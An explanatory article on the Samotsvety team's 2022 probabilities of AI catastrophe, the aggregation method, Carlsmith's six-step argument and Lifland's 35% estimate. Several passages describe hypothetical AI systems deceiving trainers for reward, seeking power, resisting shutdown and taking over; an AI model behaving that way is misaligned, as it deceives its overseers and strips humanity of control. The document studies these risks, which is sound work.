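# The Samotsvety forecasting team's probabilities of AI catastrophe and the reasoning behind them

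## Who are the Samotsvety forecasters, and what were they asked?

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters who estimate the probabilities of future events, some for clients and some for their own interest. In September 2022, eleven of them published joint estimates about the future of artificial intelligence, including a 25% chance that by 2100 AI systems pursuing unintended goals would permanently take power from humanity. Other people had estimated that risk before, but most of these eleven approached it as generalists, with public records of forecasts on matters such as elections and epidemics whose outcomes were already known.

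### From a tournament team to a group of eleven

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started as a team on Foretell, a forecasting site that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opened in 2020 for questions about technology and security policy. Users of such a site enter probabilities for questions with a definite answer, and the site scores their forecasts once the answer is known. According to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme meant to support US government policy decisions, in January 2022. By then the three had won the team competition two seasons in a row.

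They added members by invitation. Lifland, who wrote the post of 9 September 2022 presenting Samotsvety's AI forecasts, says they looked for people with very strong records and sensible comments. Most came from Good Judgment Open, the public site of the forecasting company Good Judgment, and a few from INFER and from Metaculus, another public forecasting site. Some joined through social connections, and Lifland concedes that these additions tilted the group towards effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose members commonly worry about AI.

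Six of the eleven who forecast in 2022 were highly engaged effective altruists, meaning that they were already deeply involved in the movement before they joined Samotsvety. Most of the other five had had little to do with it, and one shared its aims but took no part. Lifland did not say who belonged to which group, but he calculated a separate aggregate for the five so that readers could see whether the highly engaged members were driving the result.

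All three founders made forecasts in 2022. The other eight forecasters were Jonathan Mann, Juan Cambeiro, Tolga Bilge, Jared Leibowich, Greg Justice, Molly Hickman, Pablo Stafforini and Alex Lyzhov. Few of them worked on AI for a living. According to Samotsvety's member profiles, last updated in 2023, Bilge was studying mathematics, Cambeiro epidemiology and Justice business; Mann worked in finance, Leibowich was a data scientist, and Stafforini had trained as a philosopher. Lyzhov, the clearest specialist, was working on a doctorate in machine learning at New York University. Lifland estimated that about five of the forecasters had "some level of AI expertise", but gave only himself as an example. He had researched adversarial robustness (making models harder to fool with doctored inputs) as an undergraduate, then worked at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to open-ended reasoning.

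Those profiles describe four of the eleven (Bilge, Cambeiro, Leibowich and Mann) as superforecasters, people whom Good Judgment's tournaments have identified as among the most accurate forecasters of world events. Superforecasters' proven advantage is on shorter-term events. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, acknowledged this in 2022 when it planned to use a panel of superforecasters as judges.

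Most of the eleven Samotsvety members who made the AI forecasts did not hold the title of superforecaster, though several of those without it had outscored people who did. People often describe Samotsvety as a team of superforecasters, and Samotsvety quotes the blogger Scott Alexander to that effect on its home page.

The line-up also changes between projects. When Samotsvety estimated the risk of nuclear war in March 2022, Yagudin, Lifland, Mann and Cambeiro took part with three people who are not among the eleven. A "Samotsvety forecast" is therefore the pooled opinion of whichever members answered the survey for that project.

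### The report they read together

Before anyone asked the group for probabilities on AI, its members had spent a few weekly meetings going through Joseph Carlsmith's long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), section by section. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a large programme on AI risk. The report breaks the worry that AI might end humanity's control of its own future into six claims. By September 2022, most of the forecasters had at least read it, and those short of time had skimmed it or watched a recorded talk.

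The report concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system has three properties:

- **Advanced capabilities.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
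- **Strategic awareness.** That model is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over people would bring about.

Examples make the last two easier to understand. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense because it looks ahead through possible moves and picks those that lead to a win. It has no strategic awareness because it models only the game. A chatbot would count as a planner only if it chose its outputs because they advanced some objective of its own, so writing an excellent business plan on request would not be enough. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and would use that prediction in its planning.

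Carlsmith set this bar lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence" on purpose. A system might qualify by excelling at a handful of tasks, and he warns that some systems that qualify would not be very threatening. A high probability that APS systems arrive is therefore not yet a high probability of danger. The danger depends on the rest of the chain:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
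2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
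6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

To get a probability for the whole chain, a forecaster estimates the probability of the first claim, then of each later claim assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six numbers. The result covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith leaves out harm from people who misuse AI that does what they tell it, and accidents in which no AI system is seeking power.

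The fifth step comes closest to defining what the group went on to forecast as misaligned AI takeover. A system is "misaligned" in this narrow sense if its objectives cause it to behave in ways its designers did not intend, so crashes and bugs unrelated to its objectives don't count. Many competing systems could take over without any one of them ruling the world, and still leave humans out, just as chimpanzees have no say in how the earth is run even though no one person or government rules it. Takeover could also happen without a war, since Carlsmith thinks AI systems could gain much of their power peacefully, by selling things people want.

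The sixth step is that the takeover would also be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, loosely describes such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation. Someone who expected the AI systems to build a good future of their own could accept the first five steps and reject the sixth. Carlsmith finds the usual reasons for that optimism weak or hard to evaluate.

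### Two requests in September 2022

On 1 September 2022 Lifland published *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a long review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book about our duties to future generations. Lifland argued that MacAskill had estimated the risk of AI takeover too low, and he briefly mentioned the Samotsvety discussions as minor evidence. He had expected "tons of skepticism" about Carlsmith's report, but almost everyone had given disempowerment by 2070 a chance of at least 5%.

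The next day the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked in the comments whether the group could share its numbers. Lifland replied that nobody had recorded the earlier forecasts very well, that some members had missed sessions, and that the figures ran to 2070, whereas his review covered the whole century. He offered to collect new forecasts instead. The FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm, had separately asked the group for three other forecasts, so Lifland put all five questions into a survey and posted the results a week later.

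The published numbers are new estimates from September 2022. They came without explanations because, Lifland wrote, the forecasters had no time to write up their reasons. Most of the forecasters had read the same report and discussed it together, so their eleven estimates are not independent.

### The five questions

Two questions came out of the book review:

1. How likely is a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems arrive?
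2. How likely is transformative AI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before it arrives?

The other three came from the FTX Foundation:

3. If AGI is developed by 2070, how likely is an existential catastrophe from AI?
4. How likely is it that someone develops AGI within the next 20 years, that is, by about September 2042?
5. How likely is it that someone develops AGI by 2100?

The term *transformative AI* (TAI) comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends only on the size of the effect, not on how the systems work or whether they plan or have objectives. In principle, the world could get TAI without APS systems, from powerful tools that have no objectives, or APS systems without TAI, if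 those systems had little effect. Lifland thought his probability would not differ much between the two.

*AGI* stands for artificial general intelligence, and writers use the term in so many ways that a forecast means little without a definition. The FTX definition starts from an imagined world in which cheap AI can fully replace human labour. The Future Fund described this world two weeks after Samotsvety's post, when it announced large prizes for arguments that changed its mind about AI. For any job a human can do, there is a program that can do it for $25 an hour or less, and whole companies run with AI managers and AI workers. For the FTX questions, AGI has arrived once AI systems power a transformation as profound as the one such a world would see, even if the real world looks different. This definition, like that of TAI, is based on AI's effects, so AGI in the FTX sense is close to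 TAI and different in kind from an APS system.

The prizes covered almost the same three propositions as the FTX Foundation's questions, because the fund believed the answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the end of the year, and the prizes then looked unlikely to be paid. The two sets of numbers differ in scope. The fund's own risk estimate covered only catastrophes that follow from losing control of AGI, while Samotsvety's third question covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI. If a small group used perfectly obedient AI to seize power permanently and ruined humanity's prospects, Samotsvety would count that under question 3 but not question 1, because it isn't a misaligned takeover. The fund listed that danger separately, under "concentration of power". Lifland noted that such cases made a real difference to his own answer and guessed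 that they did for several others, though he still gave most of the weight to misaligned takeover.

### What "barring a catastrophe" takes out

The first two questions asked forecasters to assume that no other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, would wreck civilisation before anyone built advanced AI. Their answers are therefore conditional probabilities of AI takeover by 2100. These are at least as high as the unconditional probabilities, because AI could hardly take over by then if such a catastrophe came first. The unconditional probability is the conditional one multiplied by the chance that no such catastrophe comes first. To use invented numbers, if the conditional probability of takeover is 20% and there is a 10% chance that another catastrophe stops AI development beforehand, the unconditional probability is 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%.

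Lifland made the same assumption in his review because it was simpler and he thought people often do so when estimating other risks. His post sets no threshold for how bad a catastrophe has to be, but adjusting for the assumption makes little difference unless one thinks civilisation is quite likely to collapse this century for reasons unrelated to AI.

Question 1 still includes worlds in which AI development proves too hard, because the proviso does not exclude them. Those worlds lower the answer, since systems that nobody has managed to build cannot take over. Question 3 leaves them out by assuming that AGI exists by 2070. It also sets no deadline for the catastrophe, while question 1 stops at 2100. A forecaster could therefore consistently give question 3 a much higher probability than question 1.

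Questions 4 and 5 have no proviso. A forecaster who considered TAI and the FTX version of AGI the same thing should still give AGI by 2100 a somewhat lower probability than TAI by 2100, because only the AGI probability is reduced by the chance that civilisation collapses first.

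## What probabilities did the group publish in September 2022?

The eleven forecasters' pooled answers included a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if someone develops AGI by 2070. For each of the five questions, Samotsvety published the pooled answers of the whole group and of the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining, along with the lowest and highest individual answers. AGI is used throughout in FTX's sense of AI that transforms the world as deeply as cheap substitutes for all human labour would.

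| Question | All eleven | The five not highly engaged in EA | Lowest and highest answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems arrive | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| TAI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before it arrives | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
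| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The group did not publish a table of individual answers. The lowest and highest answers are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the same person gave the highest answer in more than one row. Lifland repeated two of his own estimates from his book review and pointed readers to his reasoning there. The post doesn't give the other ten forecasters' reasons or attribute figures to them by name. Lifland said he might publish some reasons later, but he did not explain why he left out the individual figures. One reader suggested a histogram, which would have answered several of the questions below.

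The five forecasters from outside EA gave much lower probabilities of disaster, but they were not sceptical about the technology. They thought TAI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole group did. Their pooled probability of AGI within 20 years was lower, at 26%, so they seem to have expected it a little later. The main disagreement was over what happens once advanced AI exists. (Whether the split shows bias among the EA members is a separate matter, and five people are few to judge it by.)

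Lifland gave no separate figure for the six highly engaged members. Given the numbers he did publish, their pooled probability of takeover must have been between about a quarter and a half.

The group's answers to the two questions about arrival by 2100 are broadly consistent. The forecasters gave TAI an 81% chance, assuming no other catastrophe comes first, and AGI a 73% chance without that assumption. If they treated TAI and AGI as the same thing, a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe would explain the gap, since 0.81 × 0.90 is 0.73. The same 10% would also explain the gap between the smaller group's 86% and 77%.

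The highest answers are harder to reconcile, because one forecaster gave TAI a 99.5% chance but nobody gave AGI more than 80%. That forecaster may have seen about a one in five chance that some other catastrophe would stop AI development, or may have thought that TAI could arrive without meeting the FTX definition of AGI. The forecaster may also have answered the two questions inconsistently, as people sometimes do in surveys. When the group next forecast AGI, it used a different definition and described the earlier 32% and 73% as a bit lower than its new figures (Samotsvety, 2023).

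### How eleven answers became one

Lifland pooled the answers to each question by removing the highest and the lowest forecast and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 25% is odds of 0.25/0.75, or one third. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.

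With eleven forecasters, nine forecasts remain after the trimming. The calculation then goes like this:

- Turn each remaining probability *p* into odds: *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*)
- Pool the odds: *O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*₉)^(1/9)
- Turn the result back into a probability: *P* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 95%. Dropping the 2% and the 95% leaves three forecasts, with odds of 1/9, 1/3 and 1. The cube root of their product, 1/27, is 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. The ordinary average is about 28% for the same three forecasts and about 36% for all five.

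Samotsvety had already preferred a trimmed aggregate in its March 2022 estimate of nuclear risk, leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts "given the extremity of outliers".

The advantage of using odds is clearest with small probabilities. If one forecaster says 10% and another says one in a thousand, the ordinary average is about 5%. If the second forecaster changes to one in ten thousand, a tenfold drop, the average is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from about 1% to about 0.3%. Some evidence suggests that the method also works in practice. On 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than either the ordinary average or the median. It was also more accurate than the ordinary average on about 850 Metaculus questions. Those questions had known answers, though, and no comparable test exists for forecasts of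 AI takeover.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against this method of taking the geometric mean of odds, also called averaging log odds. In its example, someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3%, and the ordinary average gives 5.5%. If exactly one of the experts has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that one, 5.5% is the correct answer.

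The geometric mean of odds and the ordinary average can differ enormously in extreme cases. Suppose one surveyor says a house has an even chance of collapsing tonight, and another says the chance is one in ten trillion. A sensible guest would stay elsewhere until they could rule out that the first surveyor is right. The ordinary average, 25%, fits that reaction much better than the geometric mean of odds, about one in three million, which would make the house seem safe enough to sleep in.

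Nobody outside the group can calculate the ordinary average of Samotsvety's takeover forecasts, because that requires all eleven. It would probably be higher than 25%, since an ordinary average gives more weight to a few high answers when most are low.

The published ranges include the trimmed forecasts, so the effect of the trimming can be calculated. Restoring the 3% and 91.5% forecasts raises the pooled probability of takeover from 25% to about 27%. Restoring the 4% and 98% forecasts raises the probability of existential catastrophe given AGI from 38% to about 42%. The trimming therefore lowered the published risk figures slightly, but not enough to matter much.

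### Reading 25% alongside a range of 3% to 91.5%

In reply to a reader's comment, Lifland confirmed that the ranges include the highest and lowest forecasts, which he had dropped. The most worried forecaster thought takeover was more than ten times as likely to happen as not, and the least worried thought it was about 32 times as likely not to happen as to happen. Their odds differ by a factor of about 350.

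This makes 25% a poor description of what the group believes, and it may be that no member gave that answer. The range shows how far apart the eleven forecasters were, not how unsure any one of them was, so it isn't a margin of error. Each forecaster gave a single number, and someone who answered 20% might have been fairly confident of it or ready to move to 60% after one good conversation.

Very different groups can produce the same pooled figure. Nine people who all say 25% have a pooled probability of 25%, but so do nine people who seriously disagree, with three saying 10%, three saying 25% and three saying 50%. Readers cannot tell from the published numbers which of these groups Samotsvety more closely resembled. Lifland said that in "a few cases" there were one or two outliers at each end and the other forecasts were relatively close together, but he did not say which questions he meant.

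He was not troubled by the wide ranges, which he thought were fairly common on questions this hard and came from deep differences in intuition that are difficult to resolve. Narrow ranges would have worried him more, because they might have meant that the forecasters were copying or anchoring on each other. Carlsmith, whose report the group had read, wrote that even his own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

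With so few forecasters, one person's answer could also noticeably change the aggregates. If one of the nine people whose answers counted had said 20% instead of 10%, with the same two forecasts dropped, the pooled probability of takeover would have risen from 25% to about 27%. The effect would have been larger among the five forecasters outside EA, whose pooled probability was 14%. Lifland said he trimmed the forecasts "in each case", which would leave only three answers in that group. Changing one of them from 10% to 20% would then have raised the group's probability to about 18%. Samotsvety (2022) noticed this weakness in October, while correcting an aggregation error in its latest nuclear forecasts, and said it was working on adding more forecasts.

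The September results are compatible with Lifland's earlier impression that almost all the forecasters gave at least 5% to disempowerment by 2070, and that many gave at least 10%. At least one person in September gave only 3% to takeover by 2100 and, if consistent, would have given no more than that by 2070, so Lifland was right to say "almost all". But a reader can infer very little about the middle of the group from these minimums. If six people had said 6% and five had said 12%, Lifland's description would have been just as accurate, and the pooled figure would have been about 8%.

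### How much of the risk is takeover?

The 38% is for any existential catastrophe from AI and the 25% is only for misaligned takeover, but dividing the second by the first does not give the share of the risk that the group attributed to takeover. Future Matters, a monthly newsletter about the long-term future, made this mistake when it summarised the forecasts, and first reported that takeover made up roughly two-thirds of the overall AI risk (25/38 is about 0.66).

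Lifland objected in the comments that the two percentages have different conditions. The 38% assumes that somebody has developed AGI. The 25% makes no such assumption, so it already includes a discount for the possibility that advanced AI doesn't arrive this century. To compare them, one has to take out that discount first:

- Takeover given TAI: 0.25 / 0.81 ≈ 0.31
- Takeover's share of the risk: 0.31 / 0.38 ≈ 0.82

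So takeover accounts for about four fifths of the risk, not two thirds. The newsletter, which a Samotsvety member co-wrote, corrected its text to "roughly four fifths".

The same calculation for the five forecasters outside EA gives a 16% chance of takeover given TAI, about half the figure for the whole group. They also thought takeover made up most of the catastrophe risk, with a share of about seven tenths compared with four fifths for the whole group. With so few people, that difference isn't worth explaining.

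Lifland's calculation is a reasonable fix, but it still combines answers to questions that differ, most obviously in their deadlines. A future in which TAI arrives in 2095 and AI systems take over in 2105 counts towards the 81% but not the 25%. The 38% has no deadline for the catastrophe, so it would include a takeover long after 2100 as long as AGI had arrived by 2070. This mismatch makes the calculated share too low.

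The arrival dates also differ, since the 31% covers TAI arriving at any time before 2100 and the 38% covers only AGI arriving by 2070. If an earlier arrival is more dangerous because people have had less time to prepare, the probability of takeover given AGI by 2070 should be higher than 31%, which would raise takeover's share further.

Other differences work in the opposite direction and would make the calculated share too high. For example, a forecaster could think that some AI takeovers would turn out well enough not to be existential catastrophes. Those takeovers would count towards the 25% but not the 38%. The correction is small for people who agree with Carlsmith that a good outcome after takeover is unlikely.

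Dividing 25% by 81% also assumes that takeover cannot happen without TAI. That seems safe enough, because AI systems taking permanent control of the world would be at least as big a change as the industrial revolution. The FTX Future Fund addresses the same point in its definition of AGI, which explicitly includes AI that causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential, even if economic growth never booms.

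Dividing the pooled probability of takeover by the pooled probability of TAI can also give a different result from pooling the forecasters' probabilities of takeover given TAI. Suppose one forecaster gives TAI 90% and takeover given TAI 50%, which makes takeover 45% overall. Another gives TAI 50% and takeover given TAI 10%, which makes takeover 5% overall. Pooling their overall figures gives about 17% for takeover and 75% for TAI, and dividing those gives 23%. Pooling their probabilities of takeover given TAI gives 25%. In Samotsvety's case, Lifland may also have dropped different people's forecasts on different questions. He could have avoided these problems by asking the forecasters directly for their probability of takeover given AGI by 2070.

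Four fifths is therefore best read as "most of it", which is consistent with the weight Lifland said he gave to takeover in his own answer to the broader question.

The 38% cannot be turned into an overall probability of AI catastrophe either, because the survey did not ask how likely AGI was by 2070. The answer would presumably have been between the 32% given for AGI within 20 years and the 73% given for AGI by 2100. Multiplying those two figures by 0.38 gives a chance of between 12% and 28% that AGI arrives by 2070 and an existential catastrophe from AI follows.

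The 31% is more useful for comparing the group with the Future Fund, which had asked for some of the forecasts. The fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, given AGI by 2070, which is about half of Samotsvety's figure for takeover given TAI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the fund's announcement, explained that its numbers were his own and that he meant them as fair betting odds. Samotsvety also expected AGI sooner, giving it a 32% chance by late 2042 and 73% by 2100, compared with the fund's 20% by the start of 2043 and 60% by the start of 2100.

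## Why did Eli Lifland put misaligned takeover at 35 percent?

Lifland moved the deadline in Carlsmith's report from 2070 to 2100, gave each of the report's six steps a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get 35%. He published the calculation in his review of MacAskill's book, eight days before the group's forecasts came out. It is the most detailed reasoning any member has published for a figure near the group's 25%.

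### Six steps to 2100

The table compares Lifland's probabilities with Carlsmith's original estimates for 2070, which Carlsmith listed alongside his reviewers' estimates in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Carlsmith's numbers multiply to about 5%, but by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

| Step | Lifland, by 2100 | Lifland's product so far | Carlsmith, by 2070 |
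| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 85% | 68% | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 75% | 51% | 40% |
| Unintended power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 46% | 65% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 80% | 37% | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% | 95% |

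For the timelines step, Lifland put the chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2100 at 80%. He started from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which estimates when developers could afford the computation needed for TAI. Her most demanding assumption is that they would have to copy natural selection, using as many computations as all the animals in history combined. Even then, the report gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2100, which Lifland took as a soft lower bound. He went higher because existing training methods seemed a plausible route to TAI, with 80 years left to refine them, and because AI was already speeding up AI research a little. He thought he could end up anywhere between 60% and 90%.

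**Incentives (85%).** Systems that were more general and closer to APS had so far been more useful, and Lifland expected that pattern to get stronger. He also liked an analogy from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. It was once hard to predict whether battleships would beat aircraft carriers, but in 1960 it was easy to predict that computers would have some military uses. Kokotajlo thought it was similarly easy to predict that APS systems would be useful.

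**Alignment difficulty (75%).** Lifland says it "feels very hard" to control an agent much more capable than oneself. He compares it to a child hiring an adult to run the child's company. The child can't judge the candidates' work well, so a dishonest candidate may look as good as an honest one.

A story by Cotra made the danger more concrete for Lifland. In it, a company trains an AI system on many different computer tasks and rewards it when people approve of the results. The system learns general skills, but it also learns that deceiving its trainers sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Once the company has deployed many copies, they take over, either to secure their reward for good or to pursue whatever other goals they have picked up. Neither Cotra nor Lifland expected events to follow this story closely, but Lifland found it fairly plausible.

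Lifland's biggest hope was that AI systems too weak to count as APS could do much of the research on controlling stronger ones. He wasn't sure how much this would help. He also thought there was some chance, though less than 50%, that alignment would turn out to be fairly easy, so that telling a system to behave well and testing it hard would mostly work.

**High-impact failures (90%).** Lifland expected that if one misaligned APS system was in use, many would be, because whatever made the first hard to align would affect the others too. Even if people were careful at first, the systems would become more capable and numerous, and at that point serious failures felt inevitable to him.

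Lifland put the fifth step, disempowerment, at 80%. For the fourth step to happen without the fifth, AI systems would have to be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to take over. He thinks this is a narrow band compared with the range of abilities AI systems could have. His main hopes for avoiding disempowerment were that killing everyone would turn out to be really hard, or that a huge "warning shot", a disaster short of takeover, would make people act.

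**Catastrophe (95%).** Lifland thinks most of the many values an AI system could have would, if fully pursued, leave a world with almost nothing that humans care about. MacAskill is less sure. He points out that AI agents would continue civilisation after a takeover, and says it is an open question how good that civilisation would be.

Strictly speaking, the probability of takeover is the product of the first five steps, 37%. Lifland used 35% for both takeover and the catastrophe that follows, which makes little difference because he gave the last step a 95% probability.

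### Would a warning shot help?

The narrow band and the doubts about warning shots appear in Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which Lifland found especially persuasive. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, and put the risk by 2070 above 77%.

Soares expects AI abilities to rise so quickly that developers might pass through the band in a weekend, which would make trillion-dollar warning shots rare. He also expects people to waste any they get. He argues that Covid-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet he would bet heavily against the world banning research that makes viruses more dangerous. Only a few academics back that research, while enormous businesses back AI.

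Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone gets it under control. He could easily see this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change minds, but thought such a disaster unlikely, because the AI would have to be just capable enough to cause it and no more.

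Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how wide the band is. It may be wider than Soares's example suggests, because Carlsmith's fourth step counts the damage from all failures together. Many medium-sized accidents over several years would add up to a trillion dollars of damage without any system coming close to taking over, and they would give people several chances to react.

Soares also persuaded Lifland that somebody could deploy a dangerous system even if it did not look very safe. A team might see clear warning signs and go ahead anyway, because a rival government has a copy of the system and is about to use it more recklessly. Carlsmith thought this "pretty imaginable" but was more hopeful overall, partly because he expected researchers to have years to learn what goes wrong by working with increasingly capable systems.

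### How much does one step matter?

Lifland differs from Carlsmith most on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and these two steps explain most of the gap between Lifland's 35% and Carlsmith's 5%. Using Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty in Lifland's calculation lowers the result from 35% to 19%. Using Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment instead gives 17%, and using both gives 9%.

The estimate has less room to rise, since all six numbers are already high. Even complete certainty that alignment is difficult would only raise it to 47%. Putting 95% on both alignment difficulty and disempowerment would raise it to 52%.

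Small differences at every step also add up. Five steps at 82% each give about 37%, Lifland's figure for takeover, and five steps at 76% each give about 25%, the group's figure. A typical member could have agreed with nearly everything Lifland wrote, shaved six points off each step and arrived at the pooled forecast. (The survey did not ask about the steps, so nobody knows whether this happened.)

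The same method helps explain MacAskill's much lower estimate. In an endnote, MacAskill put the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3%, and said that most of the risk he saw came from hot or cold wars between great powers. Lifland worked out from the same endnote that MacAskill gave TAI about a 33% chance of arriving by 2100. Using 33% for the first of Lifland's steps lowers his result to 14%, which is still far above 3%. MacAskill's figures imply about a 9% chance of takeover if TAI arrives, and Lifland's imply about 44%. The two disagree more about how dangerous TAI will be than about when it will arrive.

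### Does multiplying six numbers make the risk look too small?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method tends to produce answers that are much too low. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%. With *n* steps, that pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-step format.

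One cause is that people don't update enough as they move along the chain. If the first four steps have happened, companies have deployed APS systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage, which means alignment is hard and the precautions have failed. Those facts should raise the probability of the fifth step a good deal, but a forecaster may still write down the number they had in mind for today's world.

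The estimate also depends on which outcome is split into steps. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is pretty easy and researchers take it seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, gives a more extreme example in which humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. If someone gives each year a cautious-sounding 99% chance of survival, the chance of surviving all hundred is only 37%.

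Carlsmith replied that some events do require several things to go wrong, and that multiplying the probabilities is the right way to see why such events are unlikely. His example was being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. For AI, he thinks the argument needs at least three separate claims: that AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. He doubts these are as closely linked as Soares suggests, since the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives. He accepted that a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage is more likely to end in full disempowerment, and was considering raising his fifth probability.

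Lifland said his position was somewhere between the two. He finds the six steps very useful, but would like people to break the risk down in several ways and try to reconcile the answers. In his review of the report, which Carlsmith added to the collection in October 2022, he recommended thinking about "win conditions", as players do in a board game. To be safe, the world has to reach a state in which nobody deploys an AI system that could take over. Readers who ask only whether a particular system will take over can easily forget how many developers there are.

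That review also gives his estimate for the original deadline of 2070. He put the chance of APS systems by then at 65% and the second step at 90%, kept his other four numbers, and got 30%. He guessed a 35% to 40% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

Kokotajlo didn't let the multiplication decide his answer. His six numbers give about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

Soares's objection applies less to Lifland than to Carlsmith, because none of Lifland's six numbers is below 75%. A commenter called titotal had the opposite worry, and doubted that six such different questions would all have answers between 75% and 95%. For something as speculative as a struggle between human society and an unknown AI system, titotal thought the right answer could be nearly 1, or one in a thousand, or one in a billion. A single very low number would make the whole estimate very low.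 If disempowerment had a 1% chance, for example, Lifland's result would be 0.4%.

Lifland agreed that the narrow range was "a little suspicious". But Carlsmith had started with a danger he already took seriously and broken it into parts, so high numbers for the parts were not so surprising. To estimate the chance of disempowerment, Lifland suggested looking at how often more intelligent beings have disempowered less intelligent ones. In reply, titotal asked how often the side with far more weapons and people wins a war, or how often test subjects overpower their captors. Lifland accepted that the choice of comparison matters a lot and isn't obvious. This is a weakness in his estimate, because disempowerment is one of the two steps where he differs most from Carlsmith.

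### How sure was he?

When Lifland wrote his review, eight of the ten reviewers in Carlsmith's collection put the risk by 2070 at 9% or less. The two he found most compelling, Soares and Kokotajlo, gave by far the highest estimates. He was not much persuaded by Ben Garfinkel's review, which MacAskill had liked and which put the risk at 0.4%. Lifland acknowledged that many people he respected gave lower figures than his. He based his 35% on the arguments he found convincing, and it was much higher than the average of the reviewers' estimates.

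Lifland first multiplied his probabilities and got 44%, then lowered this to 40% to account for other people's views. On 6 September a reader pointed out that the product was 35%. Lifland had left out one of the 80% steps. He corrected the post and used 35% for both his own impression and his overall view, so his overall view no longer included an adjustment for other people's views.

Lifland was 90% confident that MacAskill's 3% was too low, meaning that an ideal group of, say, a hundred sensible people, given a thousand years to think about today's evidence, would probably settle on a higher number. William Kiely, another commenter, suggested that such a group might become much more certain one way or the other. If so, 90% would be too confident, because someone who thinks takeover has a 35% chance should expect a group that can nearly always work out the answer to end up near zero about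 65% of the time. Lifland replied that the group couldn't get that close to certainty because too much about the question is impossible to know in advance.

Lifland was much less sure of his own number than of his disagreement with MacAskill. He wrote that he could see himself ending up anywhere from 10% to 90% after more thought and discussion. That range covers most of the gap between the lowest and highest estimates within Samotsvety, but even its low end is more than three times MacAskill's estimate.

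### What he has said since

Lifland warns on his forum profile that he often changes his mind and doesn't necessarily endorse his past writing. He has since joined the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop. He wrote its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), with Kokotajlo and others. He discussed it in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview published in August 2026 but recorded earlier.

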